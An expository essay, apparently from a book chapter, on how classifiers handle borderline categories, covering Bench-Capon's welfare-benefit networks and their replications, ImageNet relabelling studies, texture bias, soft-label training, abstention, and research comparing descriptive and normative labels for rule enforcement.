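One half is an approximation, and the real position may have been worse. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the experiment and published the ranges from which they drew the random facts. With those ranges, a random person meets the contributions condition only 6 times in 32 and the capital condition about 3 times in 10. A network that applied conditions 2 to 5 perfectly but ignored age and distance would make about 6 mistakes in 2,400 cases and score 99.8%. Only one or two of the 2,400 people would fail on age alone. Ignoring age caused hardly any of a network's errors on the examples, so training did little to correct that fault.

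To check his explanation, Bench-Capon tested the networks on ineligible people who each failed exactly one condition. The networks' scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

### Training on near misses

Bench-Capon next changed the training cases. He again used 1,200 people who qualified and 1,200 who did not, but now each ineligible person failed only one condition. The largest network never got much above 80% on these cases. The two smaller networks scored 97.91% and 98.08% on the harder test, more than 20 percentage points higher than before.

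The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining. It ignored age before retraining and took age into account afterward, but the score did not reveal this change. The two versions are a real instance of the marketplace's programs A and B, which matched on the clear listings and differed on everything else. Bench-Capon's result is more troubling because his two networks disagreed about people whose cases were clear under the rule.

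The retrained network still had the wrong age limits. It began to accept women at about 45 and men at about 50, which was 15 years too early for both, though the five-year gap was correct. It also accepted out-patients' visitors at 40 miles, when the rule required 50. Bench-Capon called the network a little generous but did not explain the 15-year error.

An error of 15 years lowers accuracy only slightly on a test like this. One case in twelve fails on age. If their ages are spread evenly from 0 up to the limit, about a quarter of them, or 2% of all cases, fall within the 15 years that the network gets wrong. That is roughly all the accuracy the networks lost on the harder test. A benefits office would probably see a much higher error rate, because children do not apply for pensioners' benefits. If most of its applicants below the age limit were in their fifties, the network would approve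 nearly all of them.

Bench-Capon concluded that a network's level of performance is "no proof that the rationale is sound". He had found the flaw only because he knew the rule. Someone who had only the decided cases could have discovered the four conditions and mistaken them for the whole law. The flaw was not apparent from the network's raw weights either, since sex looked no more important there than some of the irrelevant inputs. Bench-Capon found the effect of sex only by testing it together with age.

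He was no more successful at extracting rules. He trained a network in reverse, with the decision as input and the facts as outputs. A fact irrelevant to entitlement should come out near 0.5. Being a spouse came out at 0.995 and absence from the UK at 0.016, as hoped. But two irrelevant facts, at 0.776 and 0.720, were further from 0.5 than two relevant ones, sex at 0.354 and distance at 0.56. Distance was bound to come out near 0.5, because people who qualify may live near the hospital or far from it, depending on the type of patient. The method treats each fact separately, so it cannot show a condition that depends on a combination of facts.

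Near misses are therefore the most useful training cases, and Bench-Capon advised including a high proportion of them. But he had to know where the boundaries lay to produce them, and a network had been appealing because it was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. He considered whether real claims might supply near misses instead. People tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so rejected claimants may well have failed narrowly and on one point. He found this plausible but not conclusive, since it assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions.

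### Whether the experiment was about open texture

Bench-Capon admitted that his rule was not open-textured. Its conditions were sharp and seemed open-textured only to someone who did not know them. He reported that similar experiments with blurred conditions gave broadly identical results, but he gave no figures.

Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, objected that Bench-Capon had modelled a whole area of law and not its open-textured terms. The objection seems right. "Spouse" has borderline cases, such as a couple who have separated without divorcing or who married in a ceremony of doubtful validity. "Absent from the UK" is also unclear if the claimant is away for a fortnight. The network received a 1 or a 0 for each of these facts, so somebody had to decide the doubtful cases beforehand. The British Nationality Act program had also left such decisions to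 its users. Aikenhead made a similar complaint about a network that Hobson and Slee trained on the Theft Act 1968, because its users had to enter whether the accused had acted dishonestly. PROLEXS, a legal expert system from Amsterdam, came closer to modelling such terms, because its designers trained a network to output whether an open-textured term applied.

The objection does not weaken Bench-Capon's warning about accuracy. If a network can score 99% without learning that a pensioner must be old, a high score is poor evidence that it has learned what "reasonable care" means. The sharp rule was useful because it let him measure the mistake.

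His cases also left out disagreement, because the generator decided every case correctly by one rule, whereas real officials may decide the same facts differently. Aikenhead points out that a network cannot give two answers to one set of inputs, so its output has to be a compromise. If 60 officials would grant a claim and 40 would refuse it, ordinary training pushes the output towards 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 turns that into a grant. A compromise may suit a court dividing the damages after a car accident, which Lothar Philipps had tried to model with a network, but it makes less sense when the officials disagree about what the benefit is for.

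### Replications and other methods

In 1993, the networks might have been too primitive or the training set too small. Steging and colleagues used modern software and repeated each experiment 50 times, with 2,400 training cases and then with 50,000. They built separate tests for age and distance, in which every other condition was met. These are their average results for the network with one hidden layer. "Ordinary" cases could fail several conditions, as in Bench-Capon's first training set.

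| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The age results are worse than they look, because 57.5% of the people in the age test were too young. A program that refused everybody would have scored 57.5%, and the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases barely beat that. On the single-failure test, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 83.3%. The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored only 72.4%, so it must have learned the other four conditions imperfectly too.

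The kind of training case mattered more than the number. Training on 2,400 single-failure cases improved the network's handling of age and distance far more than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. But comparing the two smaller training sets by the ordinary test alone would have led to choosing the wrong network, which scored 99.0% and took almost no account of distance. The age limits appeared in the right places, at 60 and 65, only with 50,000 single-failure cases.

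Steging and colleagues also reduced the rule to the age and distance conditions and removed the irrelevant inputs. Networks of the same general design then scored about 98% or more on each condition, even when the training cases could fail both. So small networks can represent these conditions. In the full problem, doing so would have improved their accuracy only slightly, although the irrelevant inputs may also have made the task harder.

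Methods for explaining a network's decisions have improved a good deal since Bench-Capon ran his network in reverse. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. SHAP exposed the fault in a network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Sex and type of patient were not among the 20 most influential inputs, and distance had no more influence than the irrelevant ones. For a network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP ranked distance and type of patient highly, as it should for a sound network, but this network got only 64.4% on the distance test. A list of influential inputs cannot show that a network is using the right inputs in the wrong way, as this one was.

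Other researchers had meanwhile applied different methods to the same invented benefit, and *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023), which Bench-Capon co-wrote, collects the results. One group searched the cases for facts that regularly occur together. They first sorted ages into under 60, 60 to 64, and over 64, which already supplied most of the age condition, and they still had trouble with distance. A program called HeRo, which infers rules with exceptions, produced a highly accurate theory that left out the contribution condition. Bench-Capon's networks handled that condition better, so two learners can both score well and be wrong about different people.

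In the most successful attempt on that list, Martin Možina and colleagues brought back the expert. They let a program learn rules, looked for cases it got wrong, and had the expert explain why. After six explanations, the program's rules were very accurate, with only the distance limit slightly off. Giving six explanations is not much work, though the expert had to know the answer in each case.

### From the invented benefit to real law

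Steging and colleagues found a similar flaw in networks trained on a real rule, the part of the Dutch Civil Code that obliges people to repair damage they have wrongfully caused. They reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. Networks trained on about 35% of these scored 98% to 99% on a regular test. For a person to be liable, the act must also be imputable to them, through fault, by law or by common opinion. On cases that depended on this requirement, the networks scored 91% to 94%, compared with 87.5% for answering "liable" every time. The researchers concluded that the networks had made little use of imputability.

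Real case files are also smaller and messier than any of the data in these experiments. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used a model of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had written the model as five issues and 32 yes-or-no facts. The researchers generated 5,000 cases from it and measured performance on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The network scored 99.49 overall but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complicated issues. Retraining on cases in which at most one issue failed raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08.

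The gain was largest when there were few training cases, which is the usual situation in law. To test the effect of errors, the researchers reversed some of the facts at random while keeping the original verdicts. The retrained network stayed ahead on the regular test until about 30% of the facts were reversed.

Random reversals are a mild form of inconsistency, however, because they have no consistent direction. The researchers' example of inconsistency in real data is a court that changes its reading of the law, so that a case it would have called a violation twenty years ago is no longer one today. By today's standard, those older decisions would all be wrong in the same direction, and a network trained on near misses drawn from them would learn the old boundary more precisely.

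## Image datasets and the edges of everyday categories

The welfare networks received facts already put into words, such as whether the claimant was the patient's spouse, whereas an image classifier has to choose the word for a picture itself. Researchers have studied how well classifiers do this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of photographs labelled with ordinary nouns such as "dough", "sunglasses" and "cat". People disagree about these labels even though no rule depends on them, so their disagreement isn't about what a rule is for. The networks also learn categories that differ from people's.

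### Where ImageNet's labels came from

ImageNet holds over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Most research uses a subset from an annual contest that began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that more than fifty institutions took part. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "whippet" under "dog".

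*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures were labelled. The dataset's creators typed each category's name and synonyms into several search engines, and gave every picture returned for "whippet" the proposed label "whippet". Paid workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at a grid of these pictures and clicked on every one that contained a whippet. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority clicked on it.

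The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. Someone checking pictures for "rifle" did not know that "assault rifle" was a separate category. The instructions also told workers to ignore other objects, so a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could be included under any of the four names, depending on which search had found it. The single label also hides disagreement. If 70% of the workers saw a whippet and that was enough to accept the picture, the dataset labels it "whippet" and leaves out the other 30% of the answers. A picture that divided the workers evenly would probably have been excluded, which leaves few penumbral cases for a classifier to learn from.

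Contestants in the ImageNet challenge could give five labels for each picture and were right if one of them matched the dataset's label. On this measure the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, while a trained human had an error rate of about 5%. Some people called the networks superhuman. That claim depends on how good the dataset's labels were, and several groups of researchers later checked them.

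### Relabelling the pictures

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 of the contest's validation pictures, which researchers use for testing, and used the guesses of ten classifiers to collect likely labels for each. When they asked workers the original question about one label at a time, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. Other workers, who had to choose among the likely labels shown together, selected far fewer labels. Objects from several categories appeared in 2,156 of the pictures, and in 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the official label as the main object. When workers saw a soldier in a *Pickelhaube*, the spiked Prussian helmet, they tended to choose the uniform, while classifiers tended to give the official label, the helmet.

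Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the validation set. They kept the official label wherever six classifiers all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 pictures to human raters. Five raters considered each proposed label and answered "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and otherwise "maybe". The researchers combined the answers into 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and dropped the 3,163 pictures for which no label survived. They counted a classifier's answer as right if it matched any of the accepted labels. The official labels were right 90.02% of the time by this standard, and the two best single classifiers were right 90.55% and 90.54% of the time.

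So the classifiers had become slightly more accurate than the labels, but they had also learned biases from the labelling process. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, yet two of the leading classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. They had evidently learned some feature of the pictures that a search for "desktop computer" tends to return, so their category was partly based on search results.

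Some distinctions in ImageNet's label set do not exist in ordinary English, such as the separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of categories that no classifier could tell apart much better than chance.

The newest relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), used seven trained annotators instead of an anonymous crowd. They judged about 12% of the official labels incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the pictures deserved several labels and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Under Beyer and colleagues' earlier labels, only 14.9% of the same pictures had several. The new annotators first marked every object they could find, including things a few dozen pixels wide. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so the annotators switched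 to marking objects that stand out at first sight.

Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but the annotators kept finding cases the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and the guidelines had to change during the work. This fits Hart's view that rule-makers cannot foresee every case. The team decided to label an object as the thing it imitates and to add a separate mark, "rendition", for toys, drawings and sculptures. This works well because it records what is in the picture and leaves open whether toy guns count as guns. The marketplace could then decide that question for its weapons rule without relabelling anything. Other cases remained doubtful. The annotators labelled white cream on skin as body paint in a photograph of a festival and as sunscreen in one of a beach, though it could have been either in both.

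### Dough and bagels

Relabelling also changes how many mistakes a classifier appears to make. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined a large classifier's 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 pictures, scored so that any of several labels could count as correct. A panel of five reviewed the mistakes, debated their disagreements and voted. They decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or pictures with a faulty official label. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel, which the classifier labelled "bagel" but whose official label was "dough".

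A classifier predicted "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, looked up its taxis and found the same car model with the same style of number plate. The prediction was right, but nobody could have confirmed it from the car alone.

Of the 378 mistakes that remained, 64% were confusions between similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object belonged to none of the 1,000 categories but resembled one of them, as when the classifier called a chinchilla a hamster. In a further 14%, the classifier relied on a proxy for the category, as when it answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor but no computer. The last 8% involved odd-looking members of a category. The panel rated about 40% of the 378 as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the categories.

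The 44% figure needs some care because the panel reviewed only cases where the classifier and the accepted labels disagreed, so it never saw pictures that both got wrong in the same way. Such a review can raise a score much more easily than lower it. The panel also gave ImageNet's own pictures priority over the dictionary sense when deciding where a category ended. That is fair to a classifier trained on ImageNet, but it makes "correct" mean something closer to "consistent with ImageNet". The difference can be large. Volkov and colleagues note that the category "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

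### Texture and shape

Even where the labels are sound, a network may reach them by a different route from people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started from photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. People and networks then sorted 1,280 of the combined pictures into 16 categories. The measure, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it, is

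shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) counts the answers that matched the shape and N(texture) those that matched the texture. Other answers drop out. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 22.1%. It called the cat an Indian elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat, had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Because texture worked as a proxy for the label, training did little to make networks learn anything else, just as it had done little to make Bench-Capon's networks learn the age limit. Geirhos and colleagues used a similar remedy, repainting the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these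 pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointing out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object and often included pieces of shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

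Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy the networks kept. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away the texture, which is evidence against a strong dependence on texture. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, ResNet-50 kept only 28%, while a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65% and twenty human participants kept 76%. They concluded that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

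The gap between 95.9% and 22.1% probably exaggerates how much people and networks differ, and "texture" may be the wrong name for part of that difference. Both experiments still found networks that matched people on ordinary photographs but differed from them on altered ones. Training with language seems to reduce the difference. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, models trained on pictures and text came closest to people, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a shift from texture towards shape on a small test set.

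### Training on the spread of answers

Keeping every person's answer preserves disagreement that a single label per picture can hide. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test pictures, about 51 per picture, and called the result CIFAR-10H.

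Suppose that 61% of people call a picture a cat and 39% call it a dog. Ordinary training uses the majority label, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to "cat". The loss is 0.49 at p = 0.61 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so training pushes p towards 1. Peterson and colleagues used the whole spread of answers, which makes the loss

−0.61 ln p − 0.39 ln(1 − p).

The average cross-entropy loss is 0.67 at p = 0.61 but 1.80 at p = 0.99. It is lowest at p = 0.61, the share of people who chose the label, so the network does best by matching the split among people.

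The researchers trained eight types of network both ways. Training on the spread raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be unlike them, in which zebras counted as horses. The gains are small, but the networks also became much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

It is less clear that the method captures open texture. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its tiny pictures make people's answers vary. Most people who hesitate between "cat" and "dog" would stop hesitating if they saw the animal, so much of the spread comes from the poor quality of the pictures. The method would work equally well on sharp pictures of things whose category people dispute, if someone collected enough answers. But the network would learn how opinion divides among the people asked, and a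 61% share does not settle what a company's rule should cover. The share could also change if people were asked whether a rule had been broken instead of what the picture shows.

### Abstaining when the score is low

The other technical reply is to let the classifier abstain and pass the case to a person. Suppose a recipe website automatically files photographs under "bagel". A wrong decision either way costs it 10 cents, and asking an editor, who we assume answers correctly, costs 2 cents. If s is the probability that the picture shows a bagel, filing it costs 10(1 − s) cents on average and leaving it out costs 10s cents. Filing is cheaper than asking when s is above 0.8, and leaving it out is cheaper than asking when s is below 0.2. The site should send everything in between to the editor.

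This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the pictures scored near 0.8 are bagels, and likewise for other scores. Engineers check this by grouping pictures with similar scores and counting the bagels in each group. But calibration is a property of the group. If 50 obvious bagels and 50 obvious teapots all scored 0.5, the classifier would pass the check at that score, although no person would hesitate over any of the pictures. And if the pictures show unbaked bagels, engineers can't do the count until someone decides whether an unbaked bagel is a bagel.

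With two labels, the formula for turning raw scores into probabilities reduces to

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the raw score for "bagel" minus the raw score for "not a bagel". Only the difference matters. Here are four photographs with invented numbers. The last two columns show how many people out of 100 would say "bagel" from the photograph, and how many with the object in front of them.

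| Photograph | Raw scores | d | s | From photo | From object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked bagel, badly blurred | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 99 |
| Ring-shaped dog biscuit, unlike anything in training | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring of raw dough | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| The same dough on a bagel shop's tray | 5.5 and 2 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 50 | 50 |

The first three get the same score for different reasons. The blurred picture contains little evidence either way, the dog biscuit has strong features on both sides, and people are divided about the dough. An editor needs a better photograph of the first and can reject the second at a glance. On the third, the editor has an opinion, but so did the 100 people, and the site needs a decision about what "bagel" is to mean. (Some rules include an instruction for cases of doubt, as the law of war does for certain civilian objects.)

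The fourth photograph, of raw dough on a tray, never reaches the editor. Most trays in the training pictures held finished bagels, so the tray adds 3.5 to the raw score and the classifier labels the dough a bagel with high confidence, although people are as divided as before. Widening the band of scores that go to the editor would help only if the band also took in nearly every real bagel. Training on the spread of people's answers would help if the training set included raw dough on trays, along with the divided answers. Somebody would have to think of that case and look for examples, as Bench-Capon had to think of his near misses.

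### Newer models

More recent researchers have tried to match the structure of human categories as well as individual labels. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), led by Lukas Muttenthaler and published in *Nature* in 2025, deals with which things people consider alike, from fine distinctions between dog breeds to coarse ones between animals and vehicles. The researchers trained one model to imitate people's similarity judgments and used it to adjust others. A classifier built on such a model should make more understandable mistakes, such as confusing a chinchilla with a hamster rather than a syringe. But similarity does not settle where a category ends, because people who agree that raw dough resembles a bagel can still disagree about whether it is one.

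Today's general-purpose models can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language, without a fixed label set. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Small error rates add up across a family, so a model with an independent 3% chance of failing each question would get all four right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), even with one try at each.

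About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. The visual questions were the easiest kind for people and the hardest for the models. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and hardly ever failed the other three. A park keeper would have to explain a similar inconsistency, such as turning away a van but admitting the same van in another colour.

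The researchers built the test from questions that earlier models had got wrong, so these figures do not measure the error rate on everyday pictures. They also removed ambiguous questions, and dropped a family of questions if fewer than three of four people could answer the original. The failures are therefore on core cases, where people have no doubt about the answer.

Models that answer in sentences can also abstain by expressing doubt or offering alternatives. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models they tested, to label the wrong answers. It labeled 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models as hedged in this way, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers in the same way, so a company that wanted to send hedged answers to a human reviewer would first have to find out how often its model hedges when it is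 right.

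## Dress codes, pet rules and the question put to labellers

ImageNet's workers labelled what was in a picture, and their labels weren't used to punish anyone. An organisation enforcing a rule can cheaply reuse such labels. If its dress code forbids short skirts, it can train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled "short skirt" and treat every match as a violation. This assumes that people who see a short skirt in a picture would also say that the wearer had broken a rule against short skirts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it often fails.

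### Four invented rules

The researchers invented four rules after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule names three features, and any one of them is enough for a violation.

| Rule | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
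| Dogs in an apartment building | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers left out features that depend on specialist knowledge or someone's intentions, so the dress code does not mention "sexually provocative" clothes. But they kept words such as "large" and "short", which have many borderline cases.

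For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Two groups of Mechanical Turk workers labelled them, with 20 people from each group labelling each item. The first group produced descriptive labels by answering three yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting any yes as a violation. The second group produced normative labels. They read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody could work in both groups for the same rule.

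People who judged the rule found fewer violations in all four settings, even though the two procedures should give the same result because each rule depends only on its three features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues also give the average size of the gap regardless of direction, which ranged from about 10 to 20 points. This figure is harder to interpret because, if opinion on a photograph is evenly split, chance alone will make two random groups of 20 people differ by an average of about 13 points. But chance would put each group ahead equally often, so it does not explain why the descriptive group nearly always found more violations.

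The researchers then tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other two rules in between. Chance alone could produce the figure for comments, because a test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. The figure for meals is probably too low, because with only 20 people in each group, about seven more people must say "violation" in one group than in the other before the difference on a closely divided item is significant.

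The gap was larger where people disagreed more. The researchers called an item contentious if at least 20% of its descriptive labels differed from the rest. The two groups gave significantly different judgments on 63.3% of contentious meals.

### One dog, three results

In an invented example under the pet rule, a photograph shows a shaggy, medium-to-large dog with its mouth open. Of the 20 people in the descriptive group, 8 say it is large, 5 say it is not well groomed and 2 say it looks aggressive. Three people each give two of these answers, so 12 people say yes to at least one feature. In the normative group, 7 of 20 say that the dog breaks the rule. The building's managers treat a dog as banned if at least half of the labellers' judgments are violations.

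| Procedure | Count | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule to each person's three answers, then count people | 12 of 20 | banned |
| Take the majority on each feature, then apply the rule | 8, 5 and 2 of 20 | allowed |
| Ask each person whether the dog breaks the rule | 7 of 20 | allowed |

Balagopalan and colleagues compared the first procedure with the third. These give opposite results at any threshold above 35% and up to 60%. At lower thresholds both ban the dog, and at higher ones both allow it. The researchers found that the gap they measured persisted across a range of plausible thresholds.

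The second procedure starts from the same factual answers as the first, but it lets the dog in because no single feature won a majority. So "establish the facts, then apply the rule" could describe either procedure. Someone has to decide whether to apply the rule to each labeller's view of the dog or to the group's view.

### What the classifiers learned

The researchers trained classifiers on each kind of label, using ResNet-50 for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They kept all 20 answers per item, much as Peterson and colleagues had trained on the spread of human answers. They tested every classifier on new items with normative labels.

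Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four rules, and they wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, replacing descriptive labels with normative ones raised accuracy by 5.54%. Keeping the descriptive labels and switching to BERT, a larger model, raised it by only 2.12%. (Which of the two models did better varied with their random starting values, so the second figure is shaky.)

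The comparison with noise gives a sense of scale, but random errors partly cancel out with enough labels. The errors here mostly run in one direction, so an organisation that bought another 100,000 descriptive labels would get a more reliably strict classifier.

"Accuracy" in these results means agreement with the normative labels. If the researchers had tested on descriptive labels, the classifiers trained on descriptive labels would presumably have been more accurate than those trained on normative ones. They defend testing on normative labels by arguing that an automated system of this kind is supposed to reproduce the judgments people would reach about violations.

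Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that descriptive labels are standard in systems that enforce rules, but companies disclose too little to prove it. Their examples include a system that checks clothing on construction sites and one that supervises online exams. They want anyone who publishes a dataset to include the question the labellers answered. Their cheapest remedy, for organisations that already have a classifier, is to test it on normative labels collected for their own rule.

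### Why people let doubtful cases pass

The subjectivity of words such as "large" does not explain the gap by itself. If people differed only in how big they think a large dog is, both groups should divide over a given dog in roughly the same proportions.

The normative group may also have answered differently because it knew more about the setting. Bare shoulders may count as "high skin exposure" in an office but not at a party, and only the people who saw the dress code knew it was for an office or school. The researchers therefore added a third group, who learned the setting before answering the descriptive questions. They were told, for instance, to consider whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their answers still differed significantly from the normative group's under every rule. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for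 meals and dogs, but for comments it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

The researchers also checked whether the form of the question affected the answers. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the violation. An order effect was plausible because Simon and Mahan found in 1971 that jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated how likely it was that the defendant committed the act. Both checks used subsamples of the items, so they could have missed a small effect.

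Part of the gap may arise because three questions give more chances for error than one. If careless labellers wrongly answer yes to any question 5% of the time, a small, tidy, friendly dog has a 5% chance of a "violation" from each person who answers one question, but a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) from each person who answers three. The results for single features suggest that this is not the whole explanation. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people in the normative group said that the feature was present, and each of those comparisons involves only one answer per person. However, the normative group had also judged whether the rule was broken, and anyone who had said that a dog didn't break it had a reason not to call the dog large.

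Balagopalan and colleagues favour a different account, in which labellers give the object the benefit of the doubt. Somebody may lose their home if a labeller wrongly says that a dog breaks the rule, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is only a mistake about the dog. The threshold formula from the marketplace example, t = F / (F + M), expresses the difference. A labeller who is 60% inclined to call the dog large says yes if the two mistakes are equally bad (t = 0.5) but no if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss (t = 0.67), even though the dog looks the same to them in both cases.

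It is plausible but untested that labellers give people the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". All four rules in the experiment are prohibitions, so the lenient answer was always "no violation". A further experiment could use a rule that grants something, such as Bench-Capon's hospital benefit, where the lenient answer is "yes, she qualifies". If labellers are giving the benefit of the doubt, the gap should reverse.

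Fuller would suggest another explanation. Someone may consider the purpose of a school meal policy and approve a lunch of fish, a few chips and a large salad because it is healthy on the whole. Struchiner and colleagues found that people applied a rule's wording more readily when they could separately record that the person was blameless. The normative group had no separate place to record that a lunch was harmless, so some of them may have done so by answering that it did not violate the policy. Giving the benefit of the doubt would affect only doubtful cases, whereas a concern for purpose could also excuse a meal that plainly contains a lot of fried food. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

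The choice of labellers and items limits how far the results generalise. All 3,373 labellers lived in the United States or Canada and had approval ratings above 98% on Mechanical Turk, and the researchers suspect that such people vary less than others would. None took part as an expert in the rule, and their answers did not affect any real tenant or pupil. The researchers also chose items in which at least one forbidden feature could arguably be present. A real apartment building would have more dogs that are obviously allowed, so the average gap would probably be smaller. The researchers hope to repeat the study with doctors or lawyers, who might be less lenient, or lenient about different things.

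### Whether judgment splits into facts and a rule

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is "a holistic process" that nobody can neatly divide into predicting facts and applying a rule. If that is right, a classifier trained on the labels "large" and "aggressive" will not judge dogs as people do, however carefully people apply those labels.

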